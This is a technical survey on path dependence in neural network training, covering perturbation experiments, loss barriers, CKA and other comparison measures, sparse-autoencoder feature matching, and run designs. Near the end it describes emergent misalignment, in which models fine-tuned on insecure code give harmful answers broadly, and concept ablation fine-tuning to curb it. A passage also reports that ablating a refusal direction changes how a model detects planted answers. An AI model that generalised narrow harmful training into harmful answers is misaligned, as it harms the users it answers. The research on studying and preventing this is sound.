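*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) came closer to isolating one event by fixing every source of randomness and changing one weight by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows. Across repeated runs, performance varied roughly as much as it did with a new data order or initialisation, both for an image classifier and for a small language model.

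Kwok and colleagues combined the two ideas. They branched training at a chosen step, removed all other noise, and changed one copy once by a controlled amount. They also confirmed that unchanged copies finished exactly the same.

### What one small change does to an image network

Kwok and colleagues used two kinds of perturbation. A batch perturbation is one extra gradient step on fresh data, rescaled to a chosen size, and a Gaussian perturbation is random noise. They measured the size of both relative to the overall size of the network's weights at initialisation.

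They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, for 25,000 steps. At the start, a batch perturbation of 0.01% was enough to leave a large loss barrier between the two copies at the end of training. Changing a single weight at initialisation was also enough, even though the change was well below the rounding noise of ordinary hardware. Sensitivity then fell sharply, and the same perturbations produced much smaller barriers when applied 0.5% of the way through training (about step 125). Halfway through training, only perturbations of about 10% still left a barrier.

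Early in training, the direction of the change made little difference, since random noise and an extra gradient step of the same size both caused large barriers. Later, noise caused smaller barriers than the gradient step. Reordering one copy's hidden units to match the other's didn't lower the barriers, so the copies had probably learned different functions rather than the same function with its units shuffled.

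Kwok and colleagues did not find the exponential growth that negative curvature would produce in either the barriers or the distance between the weights, and they leave the actual mechanism open. A longer warm-up (the opening phase in which the learning rate rises) and a wider, shallower network both made training more stable, while Adam made it less stable. Even the best combination did not remove the sensitivity at initialisation. The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on batch size and weight decay, so it offers no guidance on either.

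### The same test in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning was generally much more stable. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning started from the final pretrained checkpoint, perturbations of up to 1% left no measurable barrier.

The weights still moved apart. A perturbation of 0.001% at the start of fine-tuning left the two copies 39.4 units apart at the end, and one a thousand times larger left them 40.4 units apart. Delaying the perturbation until 10% of the way through fine-tuning only reduced the distance to about 38. In this setting, the final distance between the weights shows that a perturbation occurred, but it is almost no help in working out its size or timing.

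Kwok and colleagues repeated the test on three families of transformers:

- **Vision Transformers (ViT)**, which process images, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. They tested four models with between 86 and 632 million parameters.
- **MultiBERT**, a retrained version of BERT with saved intermediate checkpoints. They started from 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 pretraining steps and fine-tuned on five language tasks.
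- **OLMo-1B**, an open language model, fine-tuned for 5,000 steps on the mathematical word problems in GSM8K. They started from checkpoints after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining.

In all three families, earlier and larger perturbations gave larger barriers. More pretraining made the ResNet-50 more stable, but on two of the MultiBERT tasks, QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. That checkpoint also produced the most accurate fine-tuned models on both tasks, with 91% on QNLI against 84% from the earliest checkpoint, so the instability did not mean that training had failed. Later OLMo checkpoints were also less stable. Among the Vision Transformers, a model with an extra round of training on labelled images had barriers about ten times as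 high as a model of the same size without it.

Kwok and colleagues suspect that long pretraining can make a model brittle, but they did not test this explanation. Each fine-tuning result averages only two runs, and the Vision Transformer comparison uses one pair of models. The effect of timing is better supported because it appeared in all the families.

### One basin or several

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, had given reason to expect fine-tuned models to end up in the same low-loss region. They took an image network pretrained on ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned copies of it on chest X-rays and on several collections of photographs, clip art and sketches. Two copies fine-tuned on the same data generally had no barrier between them, and some networks on the line between their weights did slightly better than either copy. Networks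 trained from random weights did have barriers between them, even when they started from the same random weights.

On the photographs, the fine-tuned copies were 193 units apart, compared with 815 for the networks trained from scratch. The fine-tuned copies still differed in their representations. On the X-ray task, the CKA similarity between two of them was 0.82 in the first block of layers but only 0.16 in the last. An early change to a model could therefore have a lasting effect on its representations even if the training runs end in the same basin.

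Language models were less uniform. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their seed, but they fell into two clusters, with much smaller barriers within each cluster than between the two.

The two clusters scored 84.4% and 83.9% on ordinary test sentences. Juneja and colleagues then tested them on sentence pairs in which the second sentence reuses the words of the first but does not follow from it. The larger cluster averaged 30.1%, and the smaller one, with 12 models, averaged 9.6%. Models in the smaller cluster seemed to ignore word order and rely on shared words.

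They also followed 100 copies during fine-tuning on a paraphrase task. Copies near the edge of the smaller cluster sometimes drifted into the larger one, while those near the centre of either cluster became more firmly part of it. Longer training would not have moved these central copies to the other cluster, which is consistent with their being trapped in separate basins.

The split does not appear on every task or in every model. On a grammar task, only one of 48 copies stood apart. RoBERTa showed no clear clusters, although the barriers between its copies were about as high as BERT's. Kirk's contrast between the two models therefore holds for clusters but not for barriers. Head-first training also greatly reduced the barriers between copies of BERT, so this kind of early freezing affected which basins the runs could reach.

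Recent work mostly supports the single-basin view. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuned models as typically staying in the basin of their pretrained checkpoint. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) reports zero barriers on three datasets between copies of CLIP, an image-text model, even though each copy had trained on different examples. That result is for plain gradient descent, not Adam.

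A shared basin is therefore a reasonable first guess, but too unreliable for an experiment to depend on. Two of the 100 BERT copies picked at random would have about a 21% chance of including one from each cluster, so comparing one altered run with one control could show a 20-point gap on the trick questions even if the intervention had no effect.

### Controls for an internal intervention

**A sham change** is the same size as the real one but uses a random direction or component. It shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model in any way. Experiments on finished models show that this share can be small or large. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), removing a direction associated with derailed answers reduced them from 21 to 9 out of 50, while removing a random direction reduced them only to 19. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports no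 clear effect from random directions.

*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) gives a reason not to assume that the effect of removing a direction is specific to that direction. It measured how well models distinguish their own answers from answers whose opening someone else had planted. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the direction linked to refusals reduced the gap between the two from 27.6 points to about zero. Removing a random direction instead reduced it to 10.9 points on average across ten directions, with a range of 6.0 to 15.8. About 60% of the apparent effect could therefore come from removing any direction at all.

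In a space of 4,096 dimensions, ablating a random direction typically removes a component about 1/64 as long as the activation, probably much less than ablating a direction chosen for its strong signal. To match the sizes, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds random features to the sham until both ablations remove about the same total amount.

*DV-Lens* (2026) similarly matches each real weight edit with one random sham edit and discards pairs that differ in size by more than 2.5%. The real edits succeeded 30.8% of the time and the shams 3.1%. With only one sham per real edit, the comparison doesn't show how much shams for the same edit would vary. It would be better to draw several for each real edit.

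Matching also gets harder once training continues. *PreSO* (2026) describes a method that corrects a model's activations and trains the model towards the corrected versions. Corrections along chosen directions worked better than random ones of equal size, but a later rescaling step made the full training signals unequal. For a head held at zero for 100 steps, it makes sense to record the size of the missing output throughout, for both the real head and the sham. Kwok and colleagues' results suggest that random noise is only a mild disturbance late in training, so an extra gradient step of equal size makes a stricter sham.

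**A late change** of the same size and length tests whether the timing matters. The head misses 100 steps of training whether it is silenced during the first 100 steps or during steps 500 to 600. If both changes have the same lasting effect, that effect does not depend on the change happening early.

The learning rate usually falls during a run, which complicates this control. In three pretraining runs of 5,000 steps, Liu and colleagues found that sensitivity peaked partway through, at steps 2,000, 1,500 and 3,500, rather than declining steadily. In the first run, a weight change of 0.001% at step 2,000 made the two branches disagree on about 27% of next-token predictions 1,000 steps later. The same change at step 4,000 made them disagree on 1 to 1.5%.

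Across ten checkpoints in that run, the learning rate correlated at 0.98 with how far apart the updates ended up. A late change may therefore look harmless only because the learning rate was low when it happened. A falling learning rate can't explain the early drop in ResNet-20's sensitivity, since the rate was still rising then. In a new experiment, the easiest solution is to keep the learning rate constant until the late change is over.

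Training every branch for the same total number of steps keeps an effect of the amount of training from being mistaken for an effect of order. Pollanen's comparison of preference-tuning runs lacked this control. Frankle and colleagues had a related problem because copies that branch later have less time to drift apart. They reran the test, training every copy for the full length after branching and restarting the learning-rate schedule, and the results for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were indistinguishable from the original ones.

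When an early and a late change are compared at the same training step, the early branch has had more ordinary training since release. Saving an extra checkpoint also allows a comparison after equal training since release. The early branch at step 600 and the late branch at step 1,100 have each had 500 steps of ordinary training since release, and each has a control at the same step.

**Same-history runs** give the noise floor, which is the difference to expect without the intervention. One version makes a negligible change to a branch, such as a tiny shift in one weight, and then trains it on the same batches as the control to show what any disturbance would do. Another leaves the branch unchanged but trains it on the remaining data in a new order to show what ordinary retraining would do.

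The second floor can be much higher. In Liu and colleagues' small model, a new batch order pushed the updates almost three times as far apart as the average small change to the weights did. The floor also changes during training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports that language models with different seeds first become more alike during pretraining, then diverge sharply, then slowly converge again, though the smaller models never completed that last phase. A floor measured at one step may therefore be wrong for another, so each comparison needs its own.

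### A small design with run counts

A modest experiment could use five seeds, with seven branches per seed, to study the effect of holding the attention head at zero for the first 100 of 1,100 steps. Branches with the same seed share a starting point and, except where noted, a batch order. The learning rate stays constant until step 600.

| Branch | Runs over five seeds | New steps per seed | Meaning if it ends up like the early change |
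|---|---|---|---|
| Control, no change | 5 | 1,100 | No lasting mark |
| Early change: head off, steps 0–100 | 5 | 1,100 | – |
| Sham: two random heads of matched output size, each off in its own run, steps 0–100 | 10 | 2,200 | The choice of head did not matter |
| Late change: head off, steps 500–600 | 5 | 600 | The timing did not matter |
| One weight shifted slightly at step 0 | 5 | 1,100 | Any disturbance would do the same |
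| New batch order after step 100 | 5 | 1,000 | The mark is no larger than ordinary training noise |

Some branches need fewer steps because they start from a checkpoint saved during the control run. The total is 35 runs and 35,500 steps. Adding an exact duplicate of a control, to check that training is deterministic, brings this to 36 runs and 36,600 steps, about 33 times the compute of a single run.

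The analysis subtracts the control's score from the early branch's score within each seed and averages the five differences. The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.24 standard deviations of those differences to either side of their average. Subtracting the sham's score instead of the control's shows whether this particular head mattered.

Five seeds may not be enough. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three Greek runs, the scores had a standard deviation of 4.4 points. If the branches became as different as those independent runs, the interval with five seeds would be about 8 points either way. Halving that interval would take 12 seeds and 84 branches. Using identical batches reduces the number of seeds needed only while the branches stay similar. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the updates of two branches from the most sensitive checkpoint of a small model differed by 96% of their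 length after 200 steps, but copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters still agreed on nearly 98% of next-token predictions after 1,000 steps.

Separate basins are harder to handle because an average can hide them. If 12% of runs land in a smaller basin, the chance that at least one of five controls lands there is nearly even, so it is worth plotting every run and checking for barriers between the controls before interpreting the mean.

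Varying both the time and size of the change multiplies the number of runs. Testing four intervention times and three sizes with five seeds would need 60 runs for the real intervention alone, and more for shams at each size. To save compute, the experimenter can first run the design above once with a strong change. If the early branch can't be told apart from the shams and the noise floor, they can try a longer change before running the full sweep.

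## Measuring how far two fine-tuned models differ

Every comparison in a branched experiment measures how far apart two finished models are. The result depends on whether the experimenter compares their weights, activations or outputs. In this section, $\theta$ denotes the control's weights and $\theta'$ denotes the weights of the branch with the early change.

### Distances and barriers between weights

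The weight distance is the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights:

$$d(\theta,\theta') = \sqrt{\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta'_i)^2}$$

The distance between two models' weights takes little compute to calculate and reflects any change in them, so it is good for checking that duplicate runs match exactly. Computing it layer by layer also shows where the models differ. But its size is hard to interpret. Frankle and colleagues found that it stayed far from zero in networks that had become stable, and that it did not visibly change when they became stable.

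The loss barrier measures how far the loss rises between the two models:

$$B = \max_{0\le\alpha\le 1}\left[L(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta') - \alpha L(\theta) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta')\right]$$

Suppose the control has a loss of 0.20, the altered branch has a loss of 0.24, and a model with weights halfway between theirs has a loss of 0.52. The two end losses average 0.22, so the midpoint loss is 0.30 above the average. The barrier is 0.30 if no other point on the line between the two models exceeds its own weighted average of the end losses by more. Kwok and colleagues checked 11 evenly spaced points, including the ends.

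Frankle and colleagues instead subtracted the plain mean of the two end losses at every point. The two versions agree when the end losses are about equal, but they can differ when an intervention has damaged one model. If the end losses are 0.20 and 1.00 and the loss rises linearly between them, the plain mean gives a barrier of 0.40 even though there is no hump, while the weighted average correctly gives zero.

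A high barrier shows that the models are in different basins. Models with no barrier between them may still behave differently, and Kwok and colleagues found differences in representation between such networks.

Some barriers arise only because two networks have the same hidden units in a different order. A matching algorithm looks for the reordering $P$ that brings the second network's weights closest to the first's, and the experimenter measures the barrier again:

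$$B_{\text{matched}} = B(\theta, P[\theta']), \qquad P \approx \arg\min_P \lVert \theta - P[\theta'] \rVert_2$$

If the loss barrier between two networks mostly disappears once an algorithm has reordered one network's units to match the other's, the networks differed mainly in the order of their units. If the barrier remains, they may differ in function, or the algorithm may have missed a better ordering. This test is most useful for networks that started from different random weights. Fine-tuned copies start from the same checkpoint, and in Kwok and colleagues' Vision Transformers and BERT models, the algorithm left every unit in place.

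### Comparing activations with CKA

To compare representations, the experimenter gives both models the same $n$ inputs and records the activations at one layer. This produces two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

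where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when inputs that are similar in one model are also similar in the other. Angular CKA is $\arccos(\text{CKA})$, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to $\pi/2$. Kwok and colleagues report the angular form, but their printed formula omits a square root in the denominator. Anyone writing their own code should use the original version from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*.

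Take four inputs and a layer with two units. In the control, the first unit's activations are 1, 1, −1, −1 and the second's are 1, −1, 1, −1. The altered branch is the same except that its first unit is twice as strong. Then

$$X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\quad Y^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix}16&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\quad Y^\top X = \begin{pmatrix}8&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{64+16}{\sqrt{32}\,\sqrt{272}} \approx 0.857$$

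The angle is about 0.54 radians, or 31 degrees. The next layer could cancel the doubling, so the two models' outputs might still be identical.

Rotating the activations or changing their overall scale doesn't affect CKA, but uneven stretching like this does. Kornblith and colleagues intended this. They proved that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear change is useless when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, because it then gives all full-rank representations the same score. They also pointed out that gradient descent is sensitive to stretching, which makes stretching worth detecting in a study of path dependence.

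When two models are fine-tuned copies of the same model, researchers can also compare them more directly by computing the cosine similarity between their activations for the same input. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses both cosine similarity and CKA, because a pure rotation of the activations lowers the cosine similarity but leaves CKA near 1.

A small change to the example shows a more serious weakness in CKA. If the first unit is ten times as strong in both models and the second unit has unrelated activations (1, −1, 1, −1 in one model and 1, −1, −1, 1 in the other), CKA is 0.9999, although half the units have nothing in common. An early intervention on a low-variance direction could therefore have a lasting effect that barely changes the CKA score. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) reduces this problem by removing the five dimensions with the highest variance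 before computing the score.

### Criticism of CKA

Too few inputs can make unrelated representations look similar. For independent random activations with $p$ dimensions and $n$ inputs, the expected CKA score is roughly $p/(n+p)$, or about 0.80 with 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 inputs. Real activations usually vary along far fewer directions, so the inflation is smaller, but it is hard to know by how much. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) uses a debiased version of CKA for this reason. It also checks the results with mutual nearest neighbours, which measures how much each input's closest neighbours overlap between the two models.

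Debiasing can't remove the error completely. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, proved that CKA has no unbiased estimator. They analyse a related distance that does have one:

$$\text{CKD}^2 = S(X,X) + S(Y,Y) - 2S(X,Y)$$

Here $S$ is the numerator of CKA, averaged over inputs and units. The estimate improves with more inputs and more units, at a rate that doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are. Xiong and colleagues recommend resampling inputs and units together to get error bars. This becomes unreliable when the distance is near zero, so they suggest a permutation test in that case. They don't argue that their distance is better than CKA in general, and one drawback is that it grows when one model's activations get larger, even if nothing else about them changes.

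Other critics object to what CKA responds to:

- *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) shows that the score falls when activations move in ways that leave the classes just as easy to separate. It proposes a more robust alternative, LFM similarity.
- According to *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), irrelevant noise can lower the score of two otherwise identical representations.
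- *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two models can rank all the distances between inputs in the same order and still fail a CKA threshold.
- *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that duplicating features changes the score, and that a score generally applies only to the inputs sampled.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that language models trained to have low CKA with one another achieved it while their outputs stayed very similar. A low CKA score is therefore weak evidence that two models function differently, unless a test of their outputs or components also shows a difference.

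### Comparing outputs

Prediction disagreement is the share of inputs on which two models give different answers:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i \neq \hat{y}'_i]$$

The disagreement rate $D$, the fraction of inputs on which two classifiers predict different labels, can reveal differences between models with equal accuracy. Two classifiers can disagree on an input only if at least one is wrong, so $D$ can't exceed the sum of their error rates. In one of Frankle and colleagues' tests, pruned copies of ResNet-20 had error rates of about 11% and disagreed on 1,100 of 10,000 images, half the maximum of 2,200. Copies that split later had error rates of 8.5% and disagreed on about 350 images, or 21% of their maximum.

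A low disagreement rate can also look more important when compared with the limit. The networks from Mutlu's two training histories had average error rates of 1.4% and 1.5% and disagreed on 2.7% of images. If those figures describe the same images, the networks disagreed almost as often as their accuracy allowed.

For a language model, it makes sense to compare predictions at each position of a fixed text. If both models write freely, one different word changes the context for everything after it. Comparing whole probability distributions also catches changes in confidence that leave the top choice alone. A common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between distributions $p$ and $q$:

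$$\text{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

where $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) = \sum_k p_k \ln(p_k/m_k)$. Neither measure can detect a difference that the test inputs don't bring out.

### Probes and causal tests

A fresh linear probe tests what information a representation makes easy to read. The experimenter freezes both models, trains a new linear classifier on each one's activations, and compares their accuracy:

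$$\Delta_{\text{probe}} = \text{Acc}(\text{probe on } Y) - \text{Acc}(\text{probe on } X)$$

Each model needs its own probe, because one trained on the control could fail on the other model just because the activations had rotated. The measured difference can also depend on the amount of labelled data. In Mutlu's experiment, probes on the two histories differed by 1.0 percentage point with 25 examples per digit, 0.58 with 50 and 0.09 with 500. Testing only with many labels would have missed a possible difference in how easily a new classifier can learn from the activations.

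A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. In the linear model of ablation, the projection blocks the unwanted feature just before the readout, so a probe on the hidden layer would still find that feature at full strength.

Causal tests address this by changing a component in each finished model. The ablation effect of component $c$ is

$$A_c(\theta) = L(\theta \text{ with } c \text{ removed}) - L(\theta)$$

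and the experimenter compares $A_c(\theta')$ with $A_c(\theta)$. Take the network with two competing pathways, where an early block changed the final split from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.91 and 0.09. Both versions produce an output of 1. Removing the weaker pathway raises the loss by only 0.004, while removing either pathway from the even network raises it by 0.125. The test can miss a component's role if another does the same job, because removing either one may then do little harm. Setting activations to zero can also put a model in a state it never met in training, so it is worth repeating the test with average activations in place of zeros.

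A swap test copies a component from one model into the other:

$$S_c = L(\theta \text{ with } c \text{ taken from } \theta') - L(\theta)$$

A large rise shows that the component no longer fits the other model. It may do a different job, or the same job in a different arrangement. Swapping in both directions, and swapping neighbouring layers together, can help distinguish these cases.

For large models, testing every connection this way is expensive. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, used edge attribution patching, which estimates each connection's effect from a gradient. They compared activations $a(x)$ on a normal prompt with activations $a(x')$ on a prompt that had lost key information:

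$$s = \left|\,\mathbb{E}\,\langle \nabla_a L,\; a(x) - a(x')\rangle\right|$$

Because this is an approximation, they checked it by actually replacing the activations. Disrupting the top-ranked connections hurt performance much more than disrupting the same number of random ones.

### Why the measures disagree

How far two models differ depends on the measure. In the two-weight network, the run with no freeze ended at weights (2, 2), and the run with the longest freeze ended at (1, 4). Both multiply their input by 4, so the two models differ in their weights but not in their outputs.

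| Measure | Result for (2, 2) and (1, 4) |
|---|---|
| Weight distance | 2.24 |
| Loss barrier | 0.125, at the midpoint (1.5, 3) |
| Linear CKA of the hidden unit | 1 |
| Difference in output | 0 |
| Fresh probe on the hidden unit | No difference |
| Removing the hidden unit | Loss rises by 8 in both |
| Copying the first weight of (1, 4) into (2, 2) | Loss rises by 2 |

The barrier and the swap test depend on how the weights fit together, so they can show a difference between networks that compute the same function. CKA shows no difference when the networks' hidden activations differ only in overall scale, because it ignores scale.

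These measures also conflict in real networks. Among Frankle and colleagues' unpruned networks, copies that split later had much lower barriers than copies that split earlier, but disagreed on roughly as many images. In Kwok and colleagues' small vision models, weight distance and the barrier rose together closely enough that either could be used to estimate the other. In fine-tuned language models, the two had little or no correlation, so a large weight distance there is almost no evidence of whether two models share a basin.

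Large changes in activations also don't reliably identify the layers that matter most to a task. Li and colleagues fine-tuned four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. Representations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, but the connections that mattered most to the task were concentrated in a few layers, which often weren't the ones that had changed most. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) did find a close relationship between CKA and a causal test. Substituting a layer changed the loss most where the layer's average similarity to other layers was lowest. But this similarity is measured within one model, so the result doesn't show that a drop in CKA between two models identifies the layers that matter.

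### Features from sparse autoencoders

Researchers often want to know which features changed, and use sparse autoencoders to find out. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that reconstructs a model's activations $h$ from a few active features:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Each feature has a direction $d_i$ and a strength $z_i$, and most strengths are zero for any given token. A simple way to compare the two models is to train one autoencoder on each and match features whose directions have a high cosine similarity.

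However, autoencoders trained on the same model can also differ. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the seed. They counted two features as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. So if a quarter of the control's features are missing from the altered branch, the difference in seeds alone might explain it.

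Features from larger dictionaries can match less often between seeds. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), matches fell from 91.8% with 512 features to 54.5% with 32,768. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, found that much of what a feature becomes is settled early in the autoencoder's own training. The features that best matched a single part of speech after 5% of training still matched far better than the others at the end, so the autoencoder used to compare models is itself somewhat path dependent.

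Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features contribute little individually and lie in subspaces that do recur across seeds. To address the instability, they pool features from several autoencoders and build a new one from those that reappear most often. *Aligned Training* (2026) offers a training method that makes dictionaries more consistent, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends routinely reporting stability across seeds. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports that after retraining with a new seed, only 0.44% of features had their best match at a different position in the dictionary. Independent dictionaries wouldn't keep their features in the same positions, so this consistency probably depends on a shared starting dictionary.

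Features can also be matched by behaviour. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) compares which inputs activate each feature, and combines results from one fixed autoencoder with results from a separate autoencoder at every checkpoint. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) matches features, then uses ablation to test whether those that persist affect the model's output.

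A crosscoder avoids matching altogether by learning one dictionary for both models, with a separate direction in each. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses the relative size of those directions to judge where a feature belongs:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert d'_i\rVert}{\lVert d_i\rVert + \lVert d'_i\rVert}$$

A value near 0 means the feature is mainly in the control, a value near 1 means it is mainly in the altered branch, and 0.5 means both have it equally. Crosscoders can mistake shared features for model-specific ones, and the reverse. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that the usual sparsity penalty can make shared features look specific to one model, and uses BatchTopK, which has no such penalty. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), a standard crosscoder labelled many features as shared although their directions in the two models were almost unrelated.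 *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing versions are not sensitive enough to the subtle changes made by narrow fine-tuning, and proposes a modified version for that case. Most early interventions would make changes of this kind.

With any of these methods, the experimenter should also run the full comparison between the control and a second run with the same training history. The number of features that appear "changed" in that comparison is the noise floor.

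### Summarising results over seeds

For measures such as accuracy, which can go up or down, the paired differences from the control are enough. Distances are never negative, so even a harmless change gives an average distance above zero. The useful quantity is therefore the amount by which the distance exceeds the noise floor.

The invented figures below are values of 1 − CKA for five seeds. The floor comes from runs with one slightly shifted weight.

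| Seed | Early change against control | Shifted weight against control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

With mean difference $\bar{d}$, standard deviation $s$ and $n$ seeds, the 95% interval and effect size are

$$\bar{d} \pm t_{n-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad d_z = \frac{\bar{d}}{s}$$

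where $t_{n-1}$ is 2.78 for five seeds. The mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation 0.027, so the interval runs from 0.016 to 0.084 and $d_z$ is 1.8. The early change moved the representation further than a trivial disturbance did. A large $d_z$ means that the effect is consistent across seeds, but it can accompany a tiny difference, so the raw figure belongs beside it.

Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the seeds, can be too narrow when there are only five seeds. In Mutlu's test, a different activation function reduced the difference between histories in all five pairs, by 0.040 on average. The bootstrap interval for the change was −0.077 to −0.018. Using the reported $d_z$ of −0.97, the formula above gives an interval of about −0.091 to 0.011, which includes zero. The Wilcoxon test, a common alternative based on ranks, can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625 with five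 pairs, however large the effect.

Showing that a mark has disappeared requires an equivalence test, because a non-significant result may only mean that there were too few seeds. This involves setting a margin in advance and checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely within it. For the probes with 500 examples per digit, Mutlu used a margin of ±0.5 percentage points, and the interval was −0.04 to 0.22, which supports practical equivalence.

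### A minimum set for each kind of mark

Choosing the layers, test inputs and main measure before looking at the results prevents researchers from searching through dozens of scores for one that differs by chance. Every measure also needs the same comparisons with a sham control and a noise floor. Measures of the finished models can suggest where to look for an effect on later learning, but only further training can confirm it.

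| Kind of lasting mark | Minimum set of measures |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Score on the task and on a test of the targeted behaviour; prediction disagreement, with its maximum where one exists; loss barrier, to check for separate basins |
| Internal representation | Debiased CKA at layers chosen in advance; fresh probes with few and many labels; ablation of the changed component in both models |
| How the model learns next | Weight distance by layer before the new training; loss and target score at several points while both models train on identical new data |

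## Choosing what to change inside the model

An intervention can change the activations passed to later layers, the gradients passed back to earlier layers, or both. To compare these options, let $h$ be a token's activations at one layer, $v$ a unit vector, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the next layer's input.

| Intervention | What the next layer receives | Gradient that reaches $h$ |
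|---|---|---|
| Freezing the weights that produce $h$ | $h$ | $g$, but the frozen weights don't move |
| Clamping to a chosen value $c$ | $c$ | None |
| Ablating $v$ | $h - (v^\top h)v$ | $g - (v^\top g)v$ |
| Steering with strength $\epsilon$ | $h + \epsilon v$ | $g$, recomputed for the shifted activations |
| Penalising reliance on $v$ | $h$ | $g$ plus the gradient of the penalty |

Freezing and the reliance penalty initially leave the model's answers unchanged and affect only what it learns. The other three interventions change the answers immediately, so the model also has to adapt to that change during training. Holding an attention head's output at zero is a clamp with $c = 0$.

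Almost every experiment below keeps its intervention on throughout training and turns it off only to test the finished model. These experiments show that the intervention changed what the model learned, but they can't show that an early effect persists after the intervention ends, because they include no ordinary training after that point.

### Ablating a concept throughout fine-tuning

A model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT, is meant to let a model learn the narrow task without the broader change. Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, describe a procedure that works roughly like this:

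1. Fine-tune a copy of the model in the ordinary way.
2. Look for directions that the unwanted behaviour might use. One method is principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the copy's activations differ most from the original's. The other is a sparse autoencoder.
3. Read the text on which each direction is most active, and choose the directions that stand for unwanted concepts. For insecure code, some of these were active on text about illegal activities, violence or secrets.
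4. Return to the original model and fine-tune it with the chosen directions ablated on every forward pass.
5. Remove the ablation and use the model as normal.

CAFT with directions from principal component analysis cut misalignment 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6-fold in Mistral-Small-24B, and both models could still write insecure code. Because a model might look less misaligned just from having learned less from the data, Casademunt and colleagues trained other models on fewer insecure examples. The CAFT models were much less misaligned than these models at the same level of insecure coding. Ablating random directions or the most prominent ones reduced misalignment less than ablating the directions a researcher picked.

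Casademunt and colleagues also tried CAFT on two multiple-choice tasks in which a misleading cue agreed with the right answer in every training example. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence with the grammatically correct pronoun, and the cue was a link between gender and profession. In the other, each prompt contained two questions with two sets of answers, and the model had to ignore one of the questions. When the test data reversed the cue, ordinary fine-tuning mostly failed, while CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. Sparse autoencoders gave better directions than principal component analysis on these tasks, the opposite of the result for insecure code. CAFT failed when the two questions were about subject-verb agreement and pronouns, because the researchers could not find directions that separated these closely related concepts.

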